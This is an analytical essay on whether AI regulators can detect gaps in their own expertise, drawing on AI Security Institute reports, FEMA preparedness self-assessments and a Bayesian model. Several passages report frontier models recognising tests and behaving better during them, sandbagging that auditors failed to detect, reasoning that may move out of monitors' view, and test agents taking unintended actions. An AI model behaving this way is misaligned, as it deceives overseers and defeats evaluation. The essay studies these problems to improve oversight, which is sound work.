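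This is a reasonable response to ignorance, and it is unusually open about who has the expertise. But to verify a safety claim, someone in government has to know enough to doubt it. The Federal Aviation Administration did not know enough when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX.

According to the Carnegie study, California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that take over AI research. It also has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how to sort through the incident reports it receives. If the state gets 200 reports and has time to investigate only ten, for example, its staff must be able to recognise the ten that matter.

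These are an outside group's views of what the state lacks, so they offer some check on official confidence. But few people understand this subject, and they move between employers. Since contributing to the study, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under SB 53, and another has joined Anthropic. A member of its advisory group now works for OpenAI. Involving such people probably made the study better informed, but the state, its assessors and the companies they oversee draw on the same people and are likely to share some assumptions.

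*Trust but Verify* reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. This could help California, because another state that receives the same company's disclosures may notice something California's staff missed. The three states would learn less from each other if they all relied on the same few experts.

### Comparing countries on paper

Most international comparisons record whether a country has a strategy, a law or an institution, so they do not provide the outside check that these reports lack. For example, the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, gives countries credit for having a national AI strategy. The survey of twenty middle powers likewise recorded mandates but did not test ability.

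Researchers measure whether and when countries designate AI authorities because they can find this in public documents, but these measures may reveal little about an authority's expertise. In the EU, most of the national plans that *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* studied in 2025 gave AI duties to existing authorities instead of creating new ones. A product safety office with no AI specialists and a new agency with thirty would both count as designated authorities. Slower countries would score worse, even if they took longer because they were looking for an authority that could do the job.

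An index could include regulators' skill if countries let someone test it. For instance, researchers could send the same flawed safety report to every national authority and count how many flaws each one found. A small country with no AI strategy might score well on this test.

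## Why might gaps in understanding frontier AI be harder to notice?

Bank supervisors and health ministries learned some of what they had missed when banks failed and viruses spread. Bodies that oversee frontier AI may learn of their gaps later and from weaker evidence. They rely mainly on tests that can mislead them, the models change quickly, and many of the people who understand the models work for the companies that make them. Even those people are often wrong. But bank supervisors had versions of most of these problems, and AI testers are better off in one respect.

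### A low score may mean a weak tester

To test what an AI agent can do, testers give it a task, such as finding a flaw in a practice computer system, and let it work until it succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. They also time human experts on many of the tasks and estimate the times for the rest. They can then report the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate.

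A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how many tokens testers let it use. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours with 50 million. A small budget limits performance most on long tasks, because a task that takes a person an hour can take a model millions of tokens, and a week's work can take billions. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

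If two authorities test the same model, one with each budget, the first reports 40 minutes and misses most of what the model can do. But it ran its test properly and got a clear number, and in its results a task the model couldn't do looks just like one the testers cut short. To find out that its result was too low, the first authority would have to repeat the test with the second's budget, which is the double burden again. Rost (2026) concludes more generally in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that tests can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one.

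The AI Security Institute treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops. It now tests models at several token budgets and is working out how to find the smallest one that gives an informative result. Extra tokens sometimes make no difference, as on a healthcare test where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

Testers can also run out of hard tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the longest task in the institute's main set of cybersecurity tests would take a human 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small budget. The institute said that some of the latest models had reached the limit of what these tests could measure, and that it was building harder ones.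 An authority that didn't recognise this limit could have reported the same results as a precise measurement.

More time and computing power would help testers, but they may be getting less time and paying more for computing power. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they had far less time with models before release than they used to.

Even so, this kind of evidence isn't obviously scarcer than in banking. Supervisors could not repeat the panic at Northern Rock with one condition changed, whereas AI testers can repeat a task many times and compare their results with another laboratory's. Testers also know that stopping a capability test too early makes a model look weaker than it is. Officials can be open about what such tests leave out. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes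 the institute's results as coming from controlled tests, not real-world use.

### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test helps less if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reported that frontier models were increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Rost cites work in which models detected tests with nearly 80% accuracy.

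Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of its tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will misbehave in 5% of the remaining 20%, which is 1% of all tests. The testers would estimate its rate of misbehaviour at a fifth of the real figure. Running ten times as many tests would give them a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure. To correct it, they would need to know how often the model recognises a test, which they can't work out from the 1%.

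In *Loss of Oversight*, the full report behind the institute's May summary, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call this evaluation gaming. They think it already threatens the validity of some alignment audits, which check whether a model has harmful tendencies. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, they identify more than twenty ways current oversight methods could degrade. For example, testers can learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they act, but future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

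The AI Security Institute also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties these methods depend on.

The institute then began to track these properties. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in December that many of them were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The institute had therefore been somewhat too optimistic in May, and it discovered this within seven months because it had chosen specific properties to measure. But it could only track properties that somebody had thought of.

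One can reasonably argue that test recognition has not yet done great damage. In May the AI Security Institute judged that existing techniques largely worked well for current systems. Testers can read a model's written reasoning, monitor its actions and examine its internal computations, so they may still detect test recognition in a model that behaves well. In a personal comment on the report, Jordan Taylor described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible". The December findings make the May judgement look less secure, although they describe methods that are getting weaker rather than methods that have failed.

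### Skills lists that go out of date

Governments usually take a long time to hire staff to fill the gaps they have listed. Suppose a regulator takes 18 months to list its gaps, get a budget and fill the posts. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that models' time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over the regulator's 18 months, the time horizon would double just over twice at the first rate and nearly four times at the second.

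If models can do half-hour tasks when the regulator starts its list, the first estimate implies that they will be able to do tasks of nearly two and a half hours when the new staff arrive, and the second implies about seven hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and the institute couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

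The tester's budget also affects this estimate. For models released over the previous year, the AI Security Institute found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An authority that can only afford small tests will therefore tend to underestimate both what models can do now and how quickly its knowledge will go out of date.

Oversight bodies may need different staff when the work itself changes, though a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily require them. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing a model. A regulator that expected to examine finished models would have planned to hire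 people who could do that.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Governments that adopted this would probably want someone who could judge the documents. A regulator that wrote its skills list in 2024 had little reason to include this skill, so the gap would not have appeared on its list.

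An authority's knowledge of a particular model can also go out of date. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before its release, then received a later version of the same model, which completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

Many skills, such as designing an experiment, securing a computer system or recognising thin evidence, remain useful when the models change, and people who have them can learn a new test more easily than a generalist can. Public health has also had a more abrupt change than any in the institute's trend lines. When COVID-19 arrived, laboratories needed to expand quickly, an ability the evaluation forms had barely covered. Both fields therefore face rapid change, but AI regulators have to expect it every few months, and the EU asks its member states for a resource report only every two years.

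### How well people predicted AI progress

A regulator that plans its staffing for 2028 is predicting, at least implicitly, what AI models will do that year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to make such predictions in a tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

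In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute compared the first answers with results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| What AI models achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
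| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One outcome with a 10% chance is not very surprising, but four such outcomes together are. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The questions were closely related, so these odds are too extreme. Someone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have been wrong on all four. A regulator that made the same mistake could leave several skills off its list at once.

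The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters' median prediction was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. A regulator therefore can't fix its forecasts just by trusting specialists or by assuming that every technology will advance faster than people expect.

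The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was not more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, so this result may not be a good reason for regulators to extend trends too.

The AI Security Institute fitted a curve to models' past results on cybersecurity tasks and estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. The estimate looked solid, since leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, yet the next two models beat the trend. The institute did not present the curve as a prediction, but a regulator that used it as one would have planned for weaker models than those that appeared.

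Annual surveys at least let forecasters find out sooner that they were wrong. The AI Digest now runs one about the coming year's AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks the 2025 answers. A year is also a more useful period for a regulator than the decades covered by some of the 2022 questions. But short-term accuracy has so far been little help in identifying who is right about the distant future, since in the 2022 tournament it had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

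### Talking with specialists and doing their work

*Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, while people with interactional expertise can discuss it credibly with those who do it but can't do it themselves. A hospital manager who has spent years in meetings with surgeons may discuss an operation sensibly, and even notice that a proposal sounds odd, without being able to operate.

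Rost applies this to AI governance, which he thinks relies on interactional expertise. Regulators can talk to developers without building AI systems themselves. He argues that this expertise starts to become inadequate when a model can detect tests and hide its abilities, because regulators can no longer learn enough by asking good questions.

Interactional expertise is valuable, but it can also make a gap harder to notice. A fluent conversation with a developer's engineers is some evidence that an official understands them, but the official may also take it as evidence of being able to check their work. The engineers have little reason to correct this impression. IMF economists had a similar difficulty before 2008, when they deferred to central banks that had better data.

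Rost also draws on the philosophers John Hardwig and Alvin Goldman. Hardwig argued that it is rational to trust experts whose reasoning you can't check, because other experts challenge them. Goldman suggested ways to choose between experts, such as how they fare against rivals, whether others agree with them, how often they have been right and whether they have a conflict of interest. According to Rost, none of this works for a frontier AI system, because it has no community of equals to challenge it and it built up most of its record in tests that it can learn to game.

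He seems right about the system, but regulators mostly have to decide whether to trust the people who built it. Regulators can still apply Goldman's advice to these developers, though the developers don't do very well by it. They have plenty of rivals who would enjoy proving them wrong, but they disagree on important questions, their forecasts have been poor, and many work for a company that wants to release the model. Independent auditors could help if governments can find enough who don't depend on the companies for work.

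Some government testers can also do the work themselves. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. The institute says companies and academics also use its testing tools. Such testers have contributory expertise in testing AI models, even if they have never trained a frontier model.

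That may be enough for much of their work, since an air accident investigator doesn't need to know how to design an airliner. But it would help less with checking a company's training methods, and a national authority with no testers would still depend on conversation. The location of expertise differs from that in banking only in degree, and the size of the difference varies a lot between oversight bodies.

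### Developers can be wrong about their own systems

If the companies understood their models thoroughly, a regulator could in principle close the gaps in its own understanding by hiring their staff or demanding their documents, though this would be difficult and expensive.

Gaps in understanding frontier AI often go unnoticed. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents at several organisations, including the institute, took actions during tests that the testers had not intended. Each organisation had misjudged either what its agents would do or what its test environment would let them do. This is unusually direct evidence of misjudgement, though it covers only incidents that somebody noticed. The circumstances differed, but it is worrying that a government tester and the companies it tests made broadly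 similar mistakes in the same year.

Developers admit to some of this uncertainty. OpenAI wants to work towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be challenging, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A regulator that hired the people who write these documents would gain a great deal of skill but would still face the same uncertainty.

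A regulator would also inherit experts' disagreements. The experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed for the May report disagreed about whether honeypots, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. If a regulator reports that it has nobody who can run honeypot tests, a government could fill that post within a year and still not know whether a good result meant that a model was safe. Hiring would close the regulator's gap in expertise without closing the field's gap in understanding, and officials planning staffing could easily confuse the two.

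However, testers now discuss many of these uncertainties openly. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU met in Seoul to compare problems in testing AI agents, and completed its first guidance on best practice. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and published an account of what it had changed. By contrast, the FSA's board reaffirmed its regulatory approach after Northern Rock.

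This openness should help institutes notice gaps that one of them has already found. It will help less with blind spots they all share, which common tools and guidance may make more likely. Shared blind spots aren't unique to AI, since financial supervisors also had them before 2008.

### Where AI differs in kind

Rost's main argument is that the difficulty of overseeing AI changes in kind as models become more capable. His examples range from a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend to models that respond to being assessed and companies that write, apply and interpret their own safety rules. The tool's maker keeps its method secret, but anyone trained in statistics could assess the method if a court forced the company to publish it. Disclosure alone would not solve the problems posed by the models or by companies that set their own rules.

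His evidence doesn't establish the general pattern. He was the only person who rated the six forms of governance. The most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest institutions, so he can't separate the two causes. The US medical regulator, which has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI and has the legal power to recall them, showed the least strain. Some of the apparent difficulty of overseeing frontier AI may come from institutions that are young and lack powers. Companies assessing their own products is not new either, as the 737 MAX showed.

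Models' ability to recognise tests is the best candidate for a difference in kind between frontier AI and earlier oversight problems, although it has a precedent. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for people and documents that would explain it. A model can learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it or knowing how often it happens. Nobody knew in 2007 whether complex securities were spreading risk or concentrating it, either, but examining those securities did not change how they behaved.

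The other differences are of degree, but a large enough one can still make a procedure useless. If a regulator takes 18 months to act on a list of missing skills, the list will still be useful if those skills change every ten years, but it will be out of date if they change every six months.

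## What can be inferred from a regulator's own list of gaps?

A sceptic could argue that a government learns nothing by asking a regulator to list the gaps in its own knowledge. On this view, the regulator can notice that it lacks some piece of knowledge only if it knows what that knowledge is and why it matters. But if it knew that, it wouldn't have the gap, so it can list only gaps it doesn't have.

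A regulator can report a named gap in its expertise without understanding the missing subject. It only needs to know that the expertise exists, that its work requires it and that its staff don't have it. In the same way, a patient with appendicitis can know that he needs surgery and isn't a surgeon without understanding surgery.

Kruger and Dunning set a similar limit on their own theory. It applies when people need the same knowledge to do a task and to judge how well they did it, as in grammar. But a basketball coach can understand the game very well and know that he can't dunk. Some gaps in AI oversight are like the coach's. Staff who have read dozens of good model evaluations may know what one involves and know that they lack the engineers or computing power to run one. Judging whether a developer's safety argument is sound is more like grammar, because staff need the same knowledge to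 make the judgment and to tell whether they got it right.

The sceptic is right about unnamed gaps. Kruger and Dunning compare incompetence to anosognosia, a condition in which brain damage leaves people paralysed on one side and unable to realise it. A patient who is asked to pick up a cup with the paralysed hand may say he is tired or didn't hear the doctor. A regulator with an unnamed gap may likewise blame a late document or a short deadline when its work goes wrong. These explanations are often plausible because any one of many problems can cause a failure.

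Caputo and Dunning found in a 2005 study, summarised in The Psychologist, that people can't know how well they have done at a task because they can't see all the solutions they missed. The researchers conceded that their own study must have had omissions they couldn't identify. A regulator could honestly add the same admission to its list of gaps, but a minister couldn't use it to decide whom to hire.

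A regulator can quite easily recognise a gap missing from its own list once someone points it out, though. Dunning (2026) asked an audience what united daily troubles such as ill-fitting scissors, awkward can openers and ink-smudged hands. The answer was left-handedness, and he noted that the roughly 11% of people who live with these troubles had an advantage in answering. Right-handed people may never have thought about can openers, but they understand the problem as soon as someone mentions it. A regulator that reads *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* could likewise discover that it lacks a capability it had never considered. The tool would not help with a capability that its designers had also overlooked.

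The sceptic's argument therefore shows that a regulator's list of gaps is incomplete, but a government can still learn from it. How much the government learns depends on how many gaps the regulator has and how many of them it misses.

### What to make of a competence that isn't on the list

Suppose a government wants to know whether a regulator lacks a particular competence, and the regulator hasn't listed it as a gap. The answer depends on three numbers:

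- p is the probability, before anyone looks at the list, that the regulator lacks the competence.
- s is the detection rate, the share of its real gaps that the regulator lists.
- f is the false-report rate, the share of the competences it has that it wrongly lists as gaps.

The regulator may have left the competence off its list because it overlooked a real gap, which has a probability of p(1 − s), or because it has the competence and knows it, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − f). Bayes' theorem then gives:

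chance that an unlisted competence is missing = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

By the same reasoning:

chance that a listed gap is real = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]

Regulator A needs 20 competences and lacks 10. With p = 0.5, s = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the first formula gives 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.45), or 36%. The table adds two less favourable cases. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an AI regulator.

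| p | s | f | Chance that an unlisted competence is missing | Chance that a listed gap is real | Expected length of list, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 83% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 44% | 75% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 76% | 92% | About 5 |

The listed gaps are mostly real in all three cases, and the weakest regulator's are the most likely to be real because it has so few competences to list by mistake. It is much less safe to infer that a regulator has the competences it does not list as gaps. In the first case, the chance that the regulator lacks a given competence falls from 50% to 36% if that competence is not listed, which is useful. In the third case, that of the weakest regulator, it falls only from 80% to 76%. A minister who assumed that this regulator had every competence missing from its list would be wrong about three times out of four, and could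 not detect the problem from the list's length, which would be about the same as the others'.

If weaker regulators also detect fewer of their gaps, as the double-burden hypothesis predicts, then a short list of gaps is least reassuring when it comes from a weak regulator, which is where a government most needs reassurance. But most of this result doesn't depend on the hypothesis. With the lower detection rate, a competence that the weakest regulator doesn't list as a gap has a 76% chance of being missing. If that regulator detected 50% of its gaps, like Regulator A, the chance would still be 69%. A short list from a weak regulator therefore warrants distrust even if the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artefact.

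The formula also assumes that the regulator is equally likely to detect every gap, which is unrealistic. Suppose half of the competences are easy to notice when missing, such as having enough engineers, and the regulator detects 80% of those gaps but only 20% of the gaps in the other half. Its overall detection rate is still 50% if it lacks half of each kind. But with the other inputs as in the first row, the chance that an unlisted competence is missing is 18% for the easy kind and 47% for the hard kind. So a regulator that doesn't list a staff shortage probably doesn't have one, but the government learns almost nothing about whether the regulator's staff misunderstand what a test result means from the fact that this gap isn't listed.

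### Hiding gaps and exaggerating them

So far we have assumed that the regulator reports everything it believes. In practice, it may choose what to report in order to gain a larger budget, protect its reputation, or keep powers that ministers could give to someone else. The economist William Niskanen's 1971 model of bureaucracy, for example, assumes that officials try to maximise their budgets.

These motives damage the list in different ways. Suppose Regulator A wants a bigger budget, so it adds to its list a random half of the 14 competences it had left off. The list grows from 6 gaps to 13, of which on average 7.5 are real, so the chance that a listed gap is real falls from 83% to 58%. But the chance that an unlisted competence is missing stays at 36%, because a random half of the unlisted competences contains, on average, the same share of real gaps as the whole group.

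Now suppose the regulator is worried about its reputation instead, and hides two of the five real gaps it found. The list shrinks to four entries, three of them real. The regulator lacks 7 of the 16 unlisted competences, or 44%. These figures match the second row of the table, so a government can't tell from the list whether a regulator has noticed 30% of its gaps, or has noticed 50% and hidden some.

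Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015), in *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*, analysed how Israel's banking regulator responded to public criticism between 1996 and 2012. It tended to reject claims that it was too strict and to admit problems when critics called it too lenient, though it mostly blamed others for those problems. It was also more willing to admit problems with tasks for which it already had a poor reputation. Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013) had earlier found, in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, that the same regulator tended to say nothing about issues on which its reputation was strong.

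The German financial regulator, BaFin, behaved similarly. In *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses*, Bach, Jugl and colleagues found that it prioritised answering judgements about matters central to its mission where its reputation was weak. They also describe Rimkutė's finding that European Union agencies facing many threats to their reputation emphasised their technical expertise in documents such as annual reports and strategic plans. A regulator's self-assessment is closer to these documents than to a reply to a journalist.

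If regulators write lists of gaps in the same way, they will dwell on weaknesses the minister has already read about and omit those in areas where they have a good reputation. They may also prefer to list gaps that make them look too lenient, since the obvious remedy is more staff or stronger powers. This extrapolates from the Israeli and German studies, which cover public statements, and a regulator may be franker in a confidential form. A regulator may also omit a problem because it doesn't know about it.

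### What US states reported to FEMA

The longest-running evidence on self-reported gaps where money is involved comes from disaster planning in the United States. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required every state that receives federal preparedness grants to report each year to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on how well prepared it is. The states aren't regulators, but they have to describe their own weaknesses to a body that gives them money.

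FEMA had no way of verifying the reports in their early years, according to GAO's *FEMA Has Made Limited Progress* (2010). Officials said sending federal staff or contractors to collect and check the data would cost too much. They acknowledged that states might interpret the questions differently, but still believed the data were reliable overall.

States had an incentive to report large gaps to show that they needed money, but also to report progress, because Congress wanted evidence that earlier money had worked. *National Preparedness* (Maurer, 2013), GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that Congress gave preparedness grants $875 million less than the president had requested for 2011 and $1.28 billion less for 2012. A House committee had complained that FEMA couldn't show how the grants had improved preparedness. States that reported the same gaps every year would have made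 this harder to show. Maurer also warned that it was unclear what gaps the country had, because states set their own requirements and used individual judgement to decide whether they met them.

From 2012 to 2017, states and territories rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 32 capabilities. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) reports that 51% of their ratings for disaster housing were a 1 or a 2 in 2017, down from 56% in 2013. Cybersecurity was nearly as weak. States had therefore been reporting these gaps for years.

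States spent little of their grant money on the areas they rated lowest. Between 2013 and 2018, about 87% of $8.3 billion in preparedness grants went to the broad areas with the highest ratings. Disaster housing received about $2.4 million, or 3 cents in every $100. FEMA encouraged states to spend more on their largest gaps but didn't require it. Some places needed the money for salaries or to maintain what they already had, and some grants had to be connected to terrorism. Many states also thought that housing disaster victims was the federal government's job.

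This makes it hard to tell from the ratings whether states exaggerated gaps to get money. A state that exaggerated its housing gap could not expect much housing money as a result. High ratings and high spending could go together because the money had worked, because states wanted it to look as if it had, or because they valued those areas most. GAO's figures can't show which explanation is right.

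Real disasters provided a rough check on the ratings. State and local officials told GAO that disasters sometimes showed they were less prepared than they had thought. North Carolina lowered its housing rating in 2018 because it couldn't house everyone who needed immediate help, and other states lowered theirs after the hurricanes of 2017 and 2018. But local officials also said that coordination and public warnings, which states generally rated highly, had worked well. In Onslow County, North Carolina, the emergency operations centre helped coordinate the rescue of about 700 people. The states seem to have known roughly where they were strong and weak, but some overestimated their abilities in the weak areas. GAO visited only five states, so this may not be true of the others.

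The housing ratings also show a weakness in the formula, which treats every competence as either present or missing. The states had listed housing, so it counted as a detected gap, but some had badly underestimated how large the gap was.

### Counting the gap

FEMA began to replace the 1-to-5 ratings with quantities in 2018. GAO gives the example of a state that aims to shelter 20,000 people within 48 hours of a disaster but can shelter only 17,000, which leaves a gap of 3,000. This is a big improvement because FEMA can work out what it would take to shelter another 3,000 people, but can't do much with a rating of 2.

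States still choose their own targets. In December 2025, GAO compared ten states that had suffered recent disasters. Each had up to 33 targets for responding to a disaster, and the share they said they could meet ranged from 12% to 90%. Differences in money, staff and experience probably explain some of this, but the state at 12% may simply have set more ambitious targets. GAO's report includes an invented state that wants to start cleaning up 1,000 sites contaminated with hazardous materials within a week but can manage only 600, so it scores 60%. If it cut its target to 600, it would score 100% with the same capacity.

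The ten states also reported much smaller gaps in some areas than in others. The median state said it could meet 100% of its target for setting up a coordinated operation across the places a disaster had affected, and the lowest figure was 85%. For search and rescue, the median was 45%. The states may be better at coordination, but a shortage of rescue teams is also easier to notice than a flaw in a plan for working together. After Hurricane Florence in 2018, hundreds of people in Craven County, North Carolina, stayed in emergency shelters while trailers meant for them stood empty. The cause was coordination problems with the contractors who had to deliver and prepare the trailers, which a count of trailers would not have revealed.

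FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024) still draws on states' assessments to describe the country's gaps. Its readers therefore depend on the states to choose suitable targets as well as to report honestly.

### Why there is no correction factor for AI

A government can't correct an AI regulator's self-assessment by subtracting a number taken from another field. Health ministries' self-ratings exceeded outside ratings by 13 points, but that difference shrank when the forms changed. A regulator that describes its gaps in a few paragraphs also has no score to subtract from.

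The formula needs s and f, which the health data don't provide. To measure them, someone would have to establish independently which competences a regulator has and then compare them with its list. Without those measurements, the answer could vary widely. If f is 0.1, the chance that an unlisted competence is missing is about 13% when p is 0.3 and s is 0.7, but 78% when p is 0.8 and s is 0.2. I don't know of any evidence that rules out either case for a typical AI regulator.

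FEMA's experience suggests that a correction factor may not last even within one field. When FEMA changed its method in 2018, GAO left that year's ratings out of its comparison with earlier years. The ratings were not comparable, even though the same states were describing the same kinds of capability to FEMA.

AI creates a further problem because the competences a regulator needs keep changing. Suppose researchers had carefully measured Regulator A's detection rate at 50%. A new generation of models then requires five more competences, which the regulator lacks and has never heard of. It now lacks 15 competences and lists 5 of them, so its detection rate has fallen to 33%, even though its staff, honesty and list haven't changed. Of the 19 competences it hasn't listed, it lacks 10, or 53%, up from 36%.

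### Using the list anyway

A government can still use the list as a source of leads. Most of the listed gaps will be real unless the regulator has a strong reason to exaggerate, and many are easy to check. For example, if a regulator says it has no biologists, an official can confirm this in an afternoon.

An agency that doesn't collect such information may miss even the gaps that local officials could easily name. GAO criticised the US health department for failing to collect or analyse information on whether states and other jurisdictions could meet 15 public health and four health care capabilities, or what gaps they had. FEMA does collect such data, and although they are flawed, they showed that disaster housing was a weakness years before Hurricane Florence.

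The government should also ask how large each gap is and what target the regulator measured it against. If the gap is smaller next year, the government can then tell whether the regulator gained capability or lowered the target. This matters for schemes meant to show progress, such as the Department of Finance's *Regulator Maturity Model and Self-Assessment tool*, which Australian regulators can use to rate themselves and track how their capability changes over time.

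Asking a regulator to rank its gaps within a fixed budget can reduce its temptation to exaggerate them. A regulator that overstates one gap will have less money for the others, so it has a reason to be honest about which matters most. Ranking won't help with a gap the regulator wants to hide or hasn't noticed.

The government shouldn't assume that a regulator is strong in every area missing from its list of gaps. If an EU member state's Article 70 report says that its AI authority has adequate resources, the European Commission learns only that the state is not reporting a gap. The Commission needs some other reason to think the authority would have noticed a gap before it can treat the report as good news.

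## Which methods find gaps that self-assessment misses?

A government could infer more from the fact that a regulator doesn't report a gap if it knew how often that regulator notices its gaps. Even an honest self-assessment can't supply this figure. To get it, someone has to test the regulator on a problem with a known answer, rehearse an emergency with it, score its predictions, or bring in people with different habits.

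### Tests with known answers

In a known-answer test, an organiser prepares a sample, sends it to a laboratory and compares the laboratory's findings with what the sample contained. Forensic laboratories need such tests because nobody knows the right answer for certain in a real criminal case. But Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* points out that analysts who know they are taking a test may work differently.

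The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its analysts' casework. Its managers handle all contact with clients, so analysts have little chance to notice that a case is a mock. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how the programme works in six forensic disciplines. Between 2015 and 2018 the centre completed 901 blind samples, and its analysts recognised only 51 of them as tests. Its firearms examiners had no unsatisfactory results in 570 blind conclusions up to June 2021, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. The examiners could have truthfully said that they rarely make mistakes without knowing how often they failed to reach an answer.

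Researchers have run similar tests on people who audit AI, with discouraging results. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher carry out 10 AI safety experiments honestly, then repeat them with deliberate faults meant to change the main conclusion. This produced 10 honest research records and 12 sabotaged ones, which contained 33 planted faults in total. The 25 auditors had 90 minutes for each record. They could use AI assistants and run their own experiments, and they knew that half the records were likely to be sabotaged.

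The auditors could barely tell sabotaged records from honest ones. In a random pair of audits, one of each kind, the auditor of the sabotaged record was the more suspicious 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. In 155 chances to identify a particular fault, the auditors identified it fully 27 times and partly 14 times, and missed it 114 times.

Finding one fault was also weak evidence that an auditor had found the others. In one record, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major fault, but none of them noticed two other major ones.

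Combining audits helped less than one might hope, because some faults were hard for everyone. The average audit scored 22%, with half marks for a partial answer. Combining all the audits of each record (three to six) raised the score to 47%. It would have been roughly two-thirds if auditors had missed faults independently and every fault had been equally hard. Shenoy and colleagues then added the findings of nine AI models, but 13 faults remained that no person or model had fully identified. The researchers could count these shared misses, which usually go undetected, because they had planted the faults themselves.

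The auditors seemed to realise that they were struggling. Their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for the sabotaged records and 40% for the honest ones, which means many of them were close to admitting that they couldn't tell the two apart.

In a similar exercise, an auditing team at the UK's AI Security Institute was much more confident but mostly wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides some of its ability during a test. Another team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on them and judged only one correctly. They were over 90% sure that each of the three models that were not sandbagging was doing so, and they recommended one of the two sandbagging models as the only one fit for release. They were then given another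 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly.

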